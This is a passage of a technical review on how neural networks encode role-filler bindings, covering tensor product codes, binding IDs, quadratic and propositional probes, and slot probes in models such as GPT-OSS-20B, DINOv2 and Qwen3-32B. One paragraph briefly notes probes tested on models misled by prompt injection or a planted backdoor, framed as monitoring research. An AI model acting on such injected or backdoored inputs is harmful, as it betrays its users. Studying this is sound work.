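The comparison with ordinary patching may not show that the edit worked. Zhang and McCoy describe ordinary patching as copying from the linguist prompt into the run on the actor prompt. If they inserted the calculated activation into that same run, an edit that did nothing would have matched ordinary patching perfectly, because ordinary patching inserts the unedited h. They note that their method needs only one run of the model, which suggests that they inserted the activation into the linguist run instead, where this problem doesn't arise. They report no control that would settle the question, such as no edit,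 a random edit of the same length, or an edit with the object role in place of the subject role.

### From letter lists to GPT-OSS

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) applied the method, which they call DISCOVER, much more widely and with more controls. They began with four types of network, including transformers, that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. With roles that counted positions from both ends, average substitution accuracy was 97.3% in one of the twelve combinations of network and task and over 99% in the other eleven. The bag of words did badly in all twelve. But it did reasonably well when they trained networks to sort the letters alphabetically, which doesn't depend on the original order. So networks seem to store bindings, in a form they rely on, mainly when the task requires them.

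They next examined the activation at the full stop in seven language models. Since a language model has no separate decoder for this vector, they trained one to write out the preceding sentence, then gave it reconstructed activations. The decoder made no mistakes on simple sentences with a subject, verb and object. On more complex sentences, it often did better with reconstructed activations than with real ones. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20B, it reproduced 71% of sentences from real activations and 96% from reconstructed ones.

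McCoy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model's vectors follow a tensor product code imperfectly and that the reconstruction removes the noise. That is plausible, because the decoder had learned only from real activations. But it means that substitution accuracy doesn't measure how much information a network's own activation contains. The reconstruction starts from the correct words and positions, so it can restore information that the network has partly lost.

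The most ambitious experiment did not use the trained decoder. While GPT-OSS-20B did arithmetic, syllogisms, simple Python exercises and three kinds of sentence rewriting, the researchers replaced its activations with reconstructions at every layer and every token of the variable part of the input. In the best scheme, each token's activation contained bindings for that token and all earlier ones, with roles such as "the subject's adjective, as represented at the object noun". With this scheme, accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. Schemes in which each activation encoded only its own token did worse, so the bindings of a sentence seem to be spread over many activations.

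McCoy and colleagues also edited bindings in GPT-OSS-20B. To move "polite" from the object to the subject of "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" as the object's adjective and added the vector for "polite" as the subject's adjective. The model then behaved as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Moving adjectives this way worked 98% of the time, and the average over 31 kinds of edit was 90%. When they edited only the activation of the word in question, and not those of later tokens, replacing a word still worked nearly as well, but moving a word to another role worked much less often.

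These edits are good evidence for the steering claim when the concepts are word-role pairs, because in each edit one calculated change altered one binding and left the rest of the sentence intact. They come much closer to the evidence a defender of the slot-by-slot reading needs than the single-feature steering experiments of Park and colleagues do.

### Additivity or factoring?

None of the results so far distinguishes a tensor product from an atomic pair code, in which each pair has its own unrelated vector. The analogies, the constructed probes and the edits all use the fitted pair vectors, and would work equally well with either code.

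Most of the encoders also had vectors long enough to store every pair separately, so their good fit is no evidence of factoring.

| Experiment | Fillers, and entries per filler vector | Roles, and entries per role vector | Room to store every pair separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and McCoy, number sequences | 20 numbers, 64 entries | 6 positions, 64 entries | Yes |
| Zhang and McCoy, patching | 82 words, 128 entries | 3 roles, 4 entries | Yes |
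| McCoy and colleagues (2026), letter lists | 26 letters, 20 entries | 21 positions, 20 entries | No |
| McCoy and colleagues (2026), word lists | 300 nouns, 300 entries | 12 positions, 100 entries | Yes |
| McCoy and colleagues (2026), simple sentences | 96 words, 100 entries | 3 roles, 100 entries | Yes |

The letter lists are the only case where pairs must share structure. At least six of the 26 letter vectors must be weighted sums of the others, with the same weights in every position. This compression is mild, and a decoder that tolerates small errors may still work when a few letters are fitted poorly.

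An obvious comparison for the patching experiment would be an encoder with one free vector for each of the 159 role-filler pairs. It would probably produce equally good edits, in which case the edits would support the claim that hidden states are sums of pair vectors, but not the claim that each pair vector factors into a role and a filler.

Predicting unseen pairs is a better test. Zhang and McCoy withheld some pairs from the fit, and on number sequences containing those pairs, substitution accuracy averaged 94%. It was still 100% for the simple recurrent networks but fell to 82% for the GRU that copied sequences. For sentences with withheld pairs, the encoders explained 95% of the variance on average, compared with 97% for other new sentences.

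The sentence result is clearly better than an encoder with no information about the missing pairs would achieve. Such an encoder would leave about half the variance unexplained if subjects and objects contribute equally to it. But R² doesn't show that the encoder put the missing word in the right role. Suppose a word contributes nearly the same vector as subject and as object, with only a small difference marking the role. An encoder could then reuse the object vector for a missing subject and explain most of the variance while getting the binding wrong.

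McCoy and colleagues' 2026 test deals with this problem by assuming that the reconstruction conveys which fillers are present, then calculating how often a decoder could put them in the right places by luck. With one withheld pair, the answer follows by elimination. The chance of being right is 50% with two pairs, 17% with three, and 1/n! with n pairs. An encoder has to beat these figures to show that the network combines roles and fillers systematically.

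Most of the networks passed the test, often by a wide margin. The full-stop activations of all seven language models passed, as did GPT-OSS-20B on every task except arithmetic. Among the letter networks, only the transformer that interleaved letters failed. McCoy and colleagues also tested the method on artificial codes whose structure they knew. It predicted withheld pairs when the code was systematic, but failed when each pair had its own arbitrary vector.

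This is the best evidence for factoring in either study, because an atomic pair code gives no basis for predicting a missing pair. McCoy and colleagues found that the encoders generalised better when trained with a penalty that tends to push whole groups of weights to zero. They accept that networks may also store some atomic pairs.

As in Zhang and McCoy's test, the networks had already been trained on the withheld pairs. McCoy and colleagues point out that networks often handle new combinations badly, and they suggest a possible reason. In older word embeddings, each word has a separate entry in a table, and training may arrange the entries so that the vectors for "king" and "queen" differ in the same way as those for "man" and "woman". But if "queen" never appeared in training, its vector would not be moved to the right place. A network could likewise learn a systematic arrangement of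 the pairs in its training data without being able to extend it to new pairs.

### Position as magnitude

Csordás, Potts and colleagues describe a very different code in *Recurrent neural networks learn to store and generate sequences using non-linear representations* (2024). In their networks, a token's vector points in the same direction wherever the token occurs, and the vector's length encodes the token's position.

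This is still a sum of tensor products, but each role vector is a single number, as in the earlier example that kept only one column of the table, so exact unbinding is impossible. Suppose that the tokens are a = 1 and b = −1, and that the three positions have the roles 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The sequence a, b, a then has the code 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. The eight possible sequences all have different codes:

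| Sequence | bbb | bba | bab | baa | abb | aba | aab | aaa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | −1.75 | −1.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

A linear probe can cut this line in only one place. A cut at 0 identifies the first token in all eight sequences. The second token runs b, b, a, a, b, b, a, a along the line, so the best cut identifies it in six of the eight sequences, or 75%. The third token alternates at every step, so the best cut identifies it in five, or about 63%.

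Filler vectors with more dimensions don't help. If a and b are two independent vectors, a linear readout can recover the total weight of each token in the sequence. The total for a is 0.5 when a is only in second place, 1 when it is only in first place, and 1.5 when it is only in the first two places. "The second token is a" is therefore true at 0.5, false at 1 and true at 1.5. The weight of b adds no information, because the two totals always sum to 1.75.

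A nonlinear decoder can recover the whole sequence one token at a time. For example, the code 0.75 is positive, so the first token is a. Subtracting 1 and doubling gives −0.5, so the second token is b. Adding 1 and doubling again gives 1, so the third is a. A recurrent decoder is well suited to this procedure because it produces one token per step and updates its state in between.

The magnitude code therefore satisfies two of the three claims known as the linear representation hypothesis. The sum claim holds because each token-position pair contributes a fixed vector. The steering claim holds for pairs because adding 0.5(b − a) changes the second token from a to b whatever the other tokens are. The probe claim fails. Ablation can't isolate a binding in this code either, since removing the direction for a token removes that token from every position.

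Reconstruction also succeeds in Zhang and McCoy's gated networks, but linear readout is again incomplete. The table gives the percentage accuracy of linear probes on the networks that reversed sequences. Random guessing would score 5%.

| Position in the input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, trained probe | 58.7 | 85.8 | 91.5 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GRU, constructed probe | 57.3 | 76.7 | 84.7 | 97.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
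| LSTM, trained probe | 65.9 | 70.6 | 75.4 | 87.1 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| LSTM, constructed probe | 75.6 | 63.5 | 68.2 | 82.7 | 98.8 | 100.0 |

The encoders for these two networks had substitution accuracies of at least 99.96%, so a sum of bindings contains everything their decoders need, but linear probes fail to recover much of that information. For the simple recurrent network that did the same task, trained probes were fully accurate at every position.

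The pattern across positions also resembles a magnitude code that the decoder peels, in which the first number output should have the largest magnitude. A network that reverses a sequence outputs the sixth number first, and the probes decoded that number most accurately. For the GRU that copied sequences, the early positions were the easiest to decode, which also matches the output order. The LSTM that copied sequences fits less well. Its probe accuracy fell to 85% at the fifth position but rose to 96% at the sixth, and a steadily shrinking magnitude wouldn't produce that rise.

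Other explanations are possible. The positions might have separate directions so close together that noise causes probe errors. The trained probes also weren't always the best available, since the constructed probe for the LSTM's first position beat the trained one by almost ten points. And a GRU state with 256 entries can hold 120 independent pair vectors, so that network didn't need a magnitude code. Zhang and McCoy could test for a magnitude code by comparing the fitted contributions of the same number at neighbouring positions. In such a code, these would point in the same direction and differ only in length.

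## Bindings that take a product of activations to read

With a tensor product code, a linear probe can read the colour of an entity chosen in advance. Detecting that "there is a red square" is harder when the square could be any object in the scene, and in the earlier example with binding tags, only a quadratic readout could do it. Trained networks also seem to hold bindings that a probe can read only by multiplying activations together. In image models, the two factors can be parts of a single vector that summarises the whole picture. In language models, one factor can be at the token for a name and the other at the token for a property.

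### Binding measured in bits

Huang and colleagues ran their main experiment on DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer. It cuts an image into patches and keeps one vector for each patch, called a spatial token, plus a summary token for the whole image. For each test image, the researchers sampled six of eight colours and six of eight shapes, giving 36 possible objects. They scattered 18 of these across the image without overlap, using every sampled colour and shape at least once. Knowing which colours and shapes appear therefore gives little information about which objects do. If red and square both appear, the chance that the image contains a red square is still only 50%.

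The test images used 131 different choices of colours and shapes, and each choice allows about 8.06 billion sets of 18 objects. That makes about 1.06 trillion possible scenes. A bit is the amount of information that halves the number of possibilities, so identifying one scene takes 39.9 bits. Of these, 7.0 specify which colours and shapes are present, and the other 32.9 specify how they combine. Huang and colleagues define binding information as the number of bits, out of all 39.9, that the activation supplies about which objects are present.

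They estimated it with one probe for each possible object. Each probe received the activation and the correct answers for the objects earlier in a fixed order, and gave a probability that its own object was present. If a probe gives the correct answer a probability of p, its loss is −log₂ p bits, which is 0 when p is 1 and 1 when p is 1/2. The total loss over all objects estimates how much uncertainty the activation leaves about which objects are present. A poor probe can only overstate that uncertainty, so 39.9 minus the total loss is a lower bound on the binding information, apart from sampling error.

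| Probe on the summary token | Bits recovered | Share of all binding information | Share beyond feature information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5.7 | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Quadratic | 17.9 | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Deep network with four layers | 19.4 | 48.5% | 42.4% |

The linear probe recovers fewer bits than a complete list of colours and shapes would contain. It leaves uncertainty equivalent to choosing among about 20 billion scenes, compared with about 4 million for the quadratic probe. The deep probe does only slightly better than the quadratic one, so Huang and colleagues conclude that most of the readable information in the summary token is quadratic. Even the deep probe misses more than half of the total bits.

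The last column excludes information that a probe could recover from the features alone. A separate quadratic probe for features recovered 5.4 of their 7.0 bits. Subtracting those 5.4 bits from the linear object probe's 5.7 leaves 0.3 bits, or 0.8% of the available 32.9 (calculated before rounding).

The 0.8% figure understates how well linear probes do, because it subtracts feature information that a linear probe can't read. If we subtract only the 2.6 bits that the linear feature probe recovered, 3.1 bits remain, or about 9%. Huang and colleagues don't report this figure, but it follows from their losses. So linear probes find a little binding information, and quadratic probes find about four times as much.

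The quadratic probe also has 64 times as many parameters as the linear one. Memorisation can't explain its advantage, because its loss was almost the same on training images (21.4 bits) as on test images (22.0 bits), and the test images used combinations of colours and shapes absent from training. Size alone is also unlikely to explain it, since the deep probe has about 46 times as many parameters as the quadratic probe but recovers only 1.5 bits more.

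### Multiplying a colour projection by a shape projection

A general quadratic probe for one object computes xᵀWx + b, where x is the probe's input and W is a matrix with a weight for every pair of entries in x. Each of the 64 objects has its own W, so the probe for a red square needn't resemble the probe for a red circle.

Huang and colleagues then trained a version with shared weights. For a red square, it computes

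(U_red x) · (V_square x) + b

Every red object's probe uses the matrix U_red, and every square object's probe uses V_square, so eight colour matrices and eight shape matrices produce all 64 probes. This is the same readout as in the earlier example with binding tags, except that learned projections replace the red row and the square row.

Sharing the weights cut the number of parameters to a sixth and raised the loss by 2.4 bits, from 22.0 to 24.4. The shared probe thus recovers about 87% of the information that the separate quadratic probes do. This suggests that the readouts for different objects have common parts, which roughly fits the shared-structure reading. But each object now corresponds to a pair of projections that are multiplied together, rather than to a direction.

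The strength of this evidence depends on the size of the projections. If U_red returned enough numbers, training could reserve some of them for squares, some for circles and so on, and V_square could read only those reserved for squares. U_red would then contain separate vectors for red squares and red circles. The same problem arises when fitting a tensor product with vectors long enough to store every pair. Withholding some colour-shape pairs from the probe's training would test for this.

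The linear probe's failure suggests that the network doesn't multiply colours by shapes when it writes the summary token. If the token were a sum of tensor products of colour and shape, one for each object, "red square" would have its own cell in a colour-by-shape table, and a linear probe could read that cell if the table survived compression. A linear probe could also read an atomic code for the 64 objects, as long as their vectors were independent and the noise was small. The need for a quadratic readout fits better with a code that attaches both colour and shape to something else, such as a location, and leaves the match to be computed later. However, a badly compressed or distorted pair code might also produce these results, and the experiment doesn't distinguish the two.

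Huang and colleagues also warn that their probes measure what a researcher can decode, not what the model uses. This matters a lot for quadratic information, because anything that applies only a linear map to the summary token cannot read most of it. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, scores each pair by taking the dot product of an image vector and a caption vector. For a given caption, the score is linear in the image vector, apart from normalization by that vector's length. CLIP could therefore hold bindings that have little effect on its own matching score. Earlier studies found that CLIP treats scenes like unordered lists of features, but Huang and colleagues point out that those studies relied mainly on linear probes.

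### One vector for each patch

The bindings missing from the summary token are still available elsewhere in the model. Huang and colleagues trained another probe on all the spatial tokens of the same images. The probe scores each patch by its dot product with a learned query vector, averages the patch vectors with weights that depend on these scores, and applies a quadratic readout to the average. It recovered 36.8 bits, or 92.2% of the binding information, and 94.1% of the part beyond features.

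When the target object was in the image, the patch with the highest score was almost always one that showed it. The score is a dot product, so a fixed direction is enough to rank the patch with the red square above the others. Plain addition could produce this ranking. If each patch vector were the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, all perpendicular and of length 1, the query red + square would give 2 for a red square, 1 for a red circle or a blue square, and 0 for a blue circle. The superposition catastrophe arises only when several objects share one vector, and the patches mostly keep the objects in separate vectors.

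So the 92.2% doesn't show that the patches contain products. Unlike on the summary token, the probe's nonlinearity also has to locate the right patch before it can read anything.

Huang and colleagues extended the measurements to other images and models, using the summary token and the average of the spatial tokens. On photographs with human-labelled objects and attributes, DINOv2-Large and two versions of CLIP captured between 40% and 47% of the binding information beyond features. On computer-generated scenes of solid objects, DINOv2-Large captured 45.0% when the camera was low and objects hid one another, and 58.7% when the camera was high. The amount of binding information in a pooled vector therefore varies with the scene, though these experiments didn't compare linear with quadratic probes.

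### Binding IDs at two tokens

A language model also keeps a separate vector for each token. Suppose a text says Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and we then ask the model where Bob lives. Each name and its country are at different tokens, so the model needs a way to tell which country goes with which name.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models solve this with binding IDs, which are binding tags in the sense used above. In their account, the activations have an additive form:

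name token = f(name) + b(k)

country token = g(country) + c(k)

Here k is 1 for the first name-country pair and 2 for the second. The vectors b(k) and c(k) are the two halves of tag k, and they needn't be equal. To answer a question about Bob, the model reads the half at his name and then finds the country with the matching half.

Their first test replaced the activation of the first country, at every layer, with that of the first country from another text, and kept all the other activations in the context frozen. The model, usually LLaMA with 30 billion parameters, then placed Alice in the new country. When they replaced both the name and the country, the model answered a question about the new name with the new country, but gave all the options roughly equal probabilities when asked about the old name. So each token's activation seems to contain both its own word and the information needed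 to match it.

Feng and Steinhardt next checked whether the model matches names to countries simply by their positions in the text. They altered the position information that the transformer receives for each token, so that the two names gradually swapped places while keeping their activations. The model's answers hardly changed. Doing the same with the countries had a small effect, which they attribute to a general bias toward countries that appear later.

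The additive form leads to a sharper prediction. If every country token's activation includes c(1) or c(2), the average difference between second-country and first-country activations should be c(2) − c(1), since the countries average out. Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference from 500 samples. They added it to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap the tags without changing the countries. They did the same for the names. The table gives the share of answers that still matched the original text.

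| Tags exchanged | Question about the first name | Question about the second name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Between the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Between the names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Between the countries and between the names | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Exchanging either set of tags reverses the pairing, and exchanging both restores it. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, and accuracy stayed at 0.97 or above.

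### A match has no direction of its own

The four rows of that table form an exclusive or, so the earlier proof about "the same colour" applies to the model's behaviour. When asked about Alice, the model ranks France above Thailand in the first and last rows and Thailand above France in the middle ones. It couldn't produce this pattern if its preference for France over Thailand were the sum of one contribution from the name activations and another from the country activations.

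This is stronger evidence than a quadratic probe can give, because the model itself has to combine the two activations nonadditively to answer. The experiment doesn't establish that the combination is exactly a product. Feng and Steinhardt speculate that certain attention heads compare the tags, since attention scores are quadratic, but didn't identify any.

If it is a product, it works like the earlier readout for a red square, except that the two tags come from different tokens. Because the two halves of a tag can be different vectors, the model would compute b(k)ᵀMc(k′) for some matrix M, which has the same form as an attention score.

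Each part of this code satisfies the linear representation hypothesis. France's activation is the sum of a fixed vector for France and another for its tag, and adding c(2) − c(1) moves any country from the first pair to the second. But no direction in Alice's activation or in France's represents "Alice lives in France", because its truth depends on whether the two tags match. Even a linear probe that receives both activations side by side can't detect it.

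The tags do support some linear readouts. The average differences worked across many texts, so the tags must depend on the order of the pairs rather than being completely new in each text. A linear probe on a country token could therefore learn to detect "belongs to the second pair", but not "belongs to Bob" if Bob is sometimes first and sometimes second in the training texts.

Feng and Steinhardt also erased the bindings. They subtracted the tag differences from the second pair, which gave both pairs the same tag, and accuracy fell to chance. Adding suitable new tags restored accuracy, so the names and countries must have survived the erasure. Ablating the differences between roles should have the same effect in a tensor product code.

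New tags could work even if the model would not have assigned them itself. On LLaMA-13B, the researchers tried many weighted sums of the tag differences, including some with negative weights. The model answered well when the two pairs' tags were far apart, and its accuracy approached 50% as the tags came together. A comparison by dot product or distance would produce this pattern. The pattern also suggests that the tags occupy a continuous subspace rather than forming a fixed list of labels.

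Tags also transferred between tasks. In texts about three people and their countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with estimated ones. Accuracy was 0.88 with tags estimated from the same task, 0.80 with tags from a task about fruit, and 0.71 with tags from one about coloured shapes. Tags from short biographies gave only 0.47, still above the 0.31 from random vectors. The tags therefore carry fairly general information about which pair is which.

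These results come from older models, the LLaMA and Pythia families of 2023. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model they tried from both families, and their edits worked better as the models grew. They also found a question-answering task on which a model used a different mechanism, which they call direct binding. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks, and found that matching by order in the list works well near the beginning and end of a context but becomes unreliable in the middle, where the models rely on other mechanisms that give a sharper signal. Tag matching is thus one way language models bind, and long lists seem to require others.

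### Reading whole propositions

If bindings are matches, a useful probe has to compare tokens instead of classifying them one at a time. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) built such probes in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. Given a text in which Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist, the probes return WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

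The method first uses probes on individual tokens to detect the relevant words, such as names and occupations. It then pairs them using a binding subspace, a part of the activation space in which tokens that belong together have similar activations. If the text says that Greg is a nurse, "Greg" is close to "nurse" in this subspace but not to "physicist", regardless of what the words mean.

The second step is bilinear. If a matrix P projects activations into the binding subspace, a matching score between Greg's activation z and an occupation's activation z′ can be written as

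(Pz) · (Pz′) = (PᵀPz) · z′

On the right-hand side, PᵀPz is a list of weights and z′ is the activation they multiply. Within one text, these weights form an ordinary linear probe for "Greg's occupation", but they come from Greg's activation in that text, so they change whenever his tag changes. Unbinding also uses a fixed rule to produce a linear probe once one factor is known, but here the researcher can't learn the entity's vector once and reuse it everywhere.

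Finding P is harder than finding one concept direction, because one token alone isn't enough to identify a match. Feng and colleagues used a method based on a Hessian, the table of a function's second derivatives, which can isolate the interaction between two activations from their separate effects. If a score only adds the contributions of two vectors, the effect of changing one doesn't depend on the other, so the second derivatives that mix the two vectors are zero. If the score is zᵀHz′, those mixed derivatives are the entries of H.

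Feng and colleagues report that probes trained on simple templates also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. They also tested cases where a model's answers contradict its context because of a prompt injection (text that hijacks the model's instructions), a planted backdoor or a gender stereotype. In all three, the decoded propositions remained faithful to the context.

The texts in the stereotype test assign genders to people such as a nurse and a CEO indirectly, through the countries where they live. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, estimated the accuracies from the bar charts of the earlier study, which used Tulu-2-13B. By their estimates, when the text agreed with the stereotype, the model answered direct questions correctly 100% of the time and the probes were right 93% of the time. When the text contradicted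 the stereotype, the model's accuracy fell to 56% and the probes' to 83%.

The model evidently held more binding information than its answers showed. That makes propositional probes promising for monitoring, but a match in a binding subspace doesn't guarantee that the model will act on it. The tests covered a closed world with a fixed list of possible relations and properties, so they don't establish how well the method would work on unrestricted text.

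### Cells for entities and relations

A single tag is enough when each entity has one property. If a boot and a radio each have a country of manufacture, a country of design, a country they are exported to and a country that bans them, the model also has to keep track of which relation links each country to each item. Dai and colleagues studied texts with three entities and four relations, so there were twelve properties. They used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite tables of facts as short stories, 1,000 for each of five subjects, and ran the stories through Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

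They labelled each property with two numbers, the order of its entity and the order of its relation. If the radio is the second entity and "exported to" is the third relation, the country that imports the radio has the label [2, 3]. A cell is the region of activation space for one label. The cell encodes the place of a fact in the text, and the word at the token supplies the content.

To find the cells, Dai and colleagues used partial least squares, a regression method that finds directions along which the activations and the labels vary together. At layer 15, a few of these directions predicted both numbers almost perfectly. When they plotted the activations along the first two directions, the properties formed a rough grid, with entities along one axis and relations along the other.

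The grid adds less evidence than it appears to. If one direction predicts the entity number and another predicts the relation number, plotting the activations along those directions produces a grid whatever the rest of the code looks like. The small number of directions is also unsurprising, because a linear readout of two numbers needs only two directions.

The interventions are more informative. Dai and colleagues gave the model one person and a matching city as an example, then asked it to complete the same relation for another person. They moved the activation of a city in the text towards 10,000 different points on the plane. The model's score for that city peaked inside the city's original cell and declined smoothly outside it. Disturbing the activations within the subspace of cells sharply reduced accuracy, while comparable disturbances in a random subspace had little effect.

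Dai and colleagues also moved the example's activation one step along the relation direction, which raised the score of the answer for the next relation and lowered that of the original answer. Steps along the entity direction did the same for the next entity. They propose that the model takes the relation number from the example and the entity number from the name in the question, combines them at the last token, and retrieves the property from the matching cell. If so, each property has a cell as its address, but the answer still depends on a match between two activations.

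The addresses seem robust to changes in wording. Directions learned from texts with reordered or missing facts still predicted the labels in the original texts fairly well, with an R² of around 0.8. When the researchers fitted each of thirteen arrangements of entities and relations separately, R² stayed near 0.95. On a dataset of real documents, however, the directions worked best on those that most resembled the training examples.

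Transfer from one subject to another is also weaker evidence than it appears. Directions learned from texts about cities, for example, often predicted the labels poorly in texts about jobs. Adding a translation vector to the activations improved the predictions, which Dai and colleagues take as evidence of a consistent structure across subjects. But they computed a separate translation for each cell by taking the difference between its average activations in the two subjects. Adding this difference makes the cell's average in one subject equal to its average in the other, so the labels become easier to predict almost automatically. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the translations may contain information about the labels. Using the same translation for all twelve cells would be a much better test.

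Dai and colleagues also applied their method to the stereotype test. From the activation of a word such as "female", it identified the correct person 95% of the time when the text agreed with the stereotype and 94% when it didn't. This readout is linear because it only identifies whether the word belongs to the first or second person. Matching that position to the nurse or the CEO takes a further step. The comparison with propositional probes is slightly unequal, since Dai and colleagues' method was trained on explicit labels for each person's place in the text.

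### Do the entity and relation numbers add or multiply?

Dai and colleagues describe the cells as an extension of the linear representation hypothesis, and much of their evidence fits a simple additive code. Each property token would contain its own word, a vector for the entity's number and a vector for the relation's number:

property token = g(property) + eᵢ + rⱼ

Linear probes could also read both numbers from a tensor product eᵢ ⊗ rⱼ, because each token contains only one entity-relation pair. If the three entity vectors are linearly independent and the four relation vectors are too, a linear readout can assign any number to each of the twelve tables. An atomic code with twelve unrelated vectors has the same property, so accurate linear decoding isn't evidence for addition over either alternative.

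The steering experiments are weak evidence for an additive code. In an additive code, the step from the first relation to the second is r₂ − r₁ for every entity. In a tensor product it is eᵢ ⊗ (r₂ − r₁), which can point in a different direction for each entity. Steps that Dai and colleagues averaged over many examples moved the answers in the intended direction. But they report the effects as averages for each subject, so it isn't clear whether one step works equally well for every entity. They also didn't directly compare additive and multiplicative codes.

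Their data would allow a simple, direct test. Averaging the activations in each cell gives twelve vectors, in which the effects of particular cities or jobs should mostly average out. An additive code can produce all twelve from six vectors: one shared, two for differences between entities and three for differences between relations. If these six explain almost everything, the code is additive. If a substantial part remains unexplained, and vectors fitted to some cells predict it in the others, that would be evidence for a product.

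Addition would be enough for these texts because each property has its own token. It would fail if one token had to hold several cells, because the cells [1, 1] and [2, 2] would have the same sum as [1, 2] and [2, 1], which is e₁ + r₁ + e₂ + r₂.

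## Role directions, slots and ablations in language models

Language models sometimes keep facts about two entities in one token's activation, even when each entity has its own tokens. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) prepared 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters in four sentences apiece. Each description implies one of 15 traits, such as patient or ambitious. Bogdan and Lindsey recorded Qwen3-32B's activation in layer 45 of 64 at every full stop, and used it to try to identify the traits of all the characters described so far.

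### A probe with several slots

Their probe has a few linear classifiers, called slots, which all the characters share. Each character also has a router, which sets how much each slot counts towards the answer about that character. For character e and activation h, the scores for the 15 traits are

Σₖ αₑₖ Wₖᵀh

where Wₖ holds the weights of slot k and the router computes the shares αₑₖ from h. Training determines what each slot does. With four slots, one came to read the trait of the character in the current description, whichever character that was. Another read the trait of the character described just before.

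The roles in this code are therefore "current" and "previous" instead of Alice and Bob. One direction for "the current character is patient" works for all eight characters, because the token's place in the text shows whose trait it is. But at Bob's tokens, "patient" has at least two directions, one for Bob as the current character and one for Alice as the previous character.

The probe was almost perfect for the current character and good for the previous one. It did much worse for earlier characters, except the first, whose trait remained readable late in the text. Overall accuracy was 29.7% with one slot, 47.0% with two and 56.3% with four. The number of test cases for each character explains most of this. Each prompt gives 144 combinations of a full stop and a character, of which 32 concern the current character and 28 the previous one. A probe that always got the current character right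 and guessed among 15 traits for the rest would score about 27%, and one that got both right would score about 46%. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct nearly matched the one-slot and two-slot accuracies.

A probe with one slot has to give the same answer for every character at a token, so the improvement from a second slot doesn't show that the two slots use different directions. To find out whether they do, we need to compare the weights.

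### Perpendicular slots with different trait geometry

The probe's weights for the current and previous slots had a correlation of only 0.11, so the probe reads the same trait along nearly perpendicular directions in the two slots. A tensor product code with nearly perpendicular role vectors would produce this result, and the two sets of directions would then be an example of the "echo" features that Wattenberg and Viégas predicted. An atomic pair code would also produce it, because unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular.

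A second comparison bears more directly on the tensor product. For each slot, Bogdan and Lindsey measured how similar the weights were for every pair of traits, which gave two lists of 105 similarities, and then correlated the lists. The correlation was 0.34. It would have been 1 if both slots had used the same trait vectors and the map into the activations had preserved angles, because each pair of traits, such as "patient" and "calm", would then have been as similar in one slot as in the other.

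Bogdan and Lindsey conclude that the slots are not rotated copies of each other. This counts against a single shared filler table, but it rules out only the strict version, in which the slots differ by a rotation. A tensor product also lets the map W stretch the trait vectors differently in each slot. With 15 traits and no limit on the size of their vectors, this looser version would fit any two arrangements.

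A fairer test would build both slots' weights from one set of trait vectors with fewer than 14 entries each, because 15 scores have 14 independent differences. If that probe were as accurate as the original, the slots would share structure after all. The Othello probe has a similar constraint, since all squares share one set of colour vectors. When Lee and colleagues plotted what the probe read from each square, the results clustered like those vectors, except for the four centre squares, which are never empty. But because of the constraint, the probe could not have revealed a difference like the one Bogdan and Lindsey found.

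### Why a probe's weights can mislead

Both correlations compare read directions, which can differ from write directions because a probe also has to cancel anything that interferes with its prediction. A brain-imaging study, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, gives a simple example. Suppose one measurement is y − n and another is n, where y is the quantity of interest and n is noise. Adding them recovers y exactly, so the best predictor gives both the same weight, although the second contains no information about y.

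Haufe and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, are the usual source for this warning. They contrast different uses of a decoder, and point out that a surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue needs to know where a function originates. The standard correction multiplies the weights w by the covariance of the activations:

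a = Cov(h)w

The result, called the activation pattern, describes how the activations vary with the probe's output. In the example, the pattern's entry for the second measurement is zero, as long as the noise is independent of y. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) argues that the pattern, or a simple difference between average activations, is the better choice for specifying a concept.

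Probe weights also vary more from one training run to the next than the differences between averages do. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained each probe five times on different subsets of the questions and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine similarity was 0.82 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.84 for Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 0.99 for the differences between averages.

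For Qwen3-32B, this means the two slots might have different weights even if the model writes traits into them in the same way. The noise around the current character's trait probably differs from the noise around the previous one's. There is also no ceiling to compare 0.34 with, since Bogdan and Lindsey don't report how well one slot's similarities would match those of a retrained copy of itself.

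They could do a better test with little extra work. For their steering experiments, they averaged the activations over all cases in which the current character had a given trait, and over all cases in which the previous character had it. They assigned the traits at random, so the differences between these averages estimate the write directions. Comparing the averages at full stops would show whether the two slots really arrange the traits differently. (At the trait word itself, the current slot's averages would also contain the word.)

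### A readable trait that the model does not use

Bogdan and Lindsey also tested which questions the previous-character slot helps to answer. They gave Qwen3-32B lists describing six characters, in the form "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", and patched or steered the activations.

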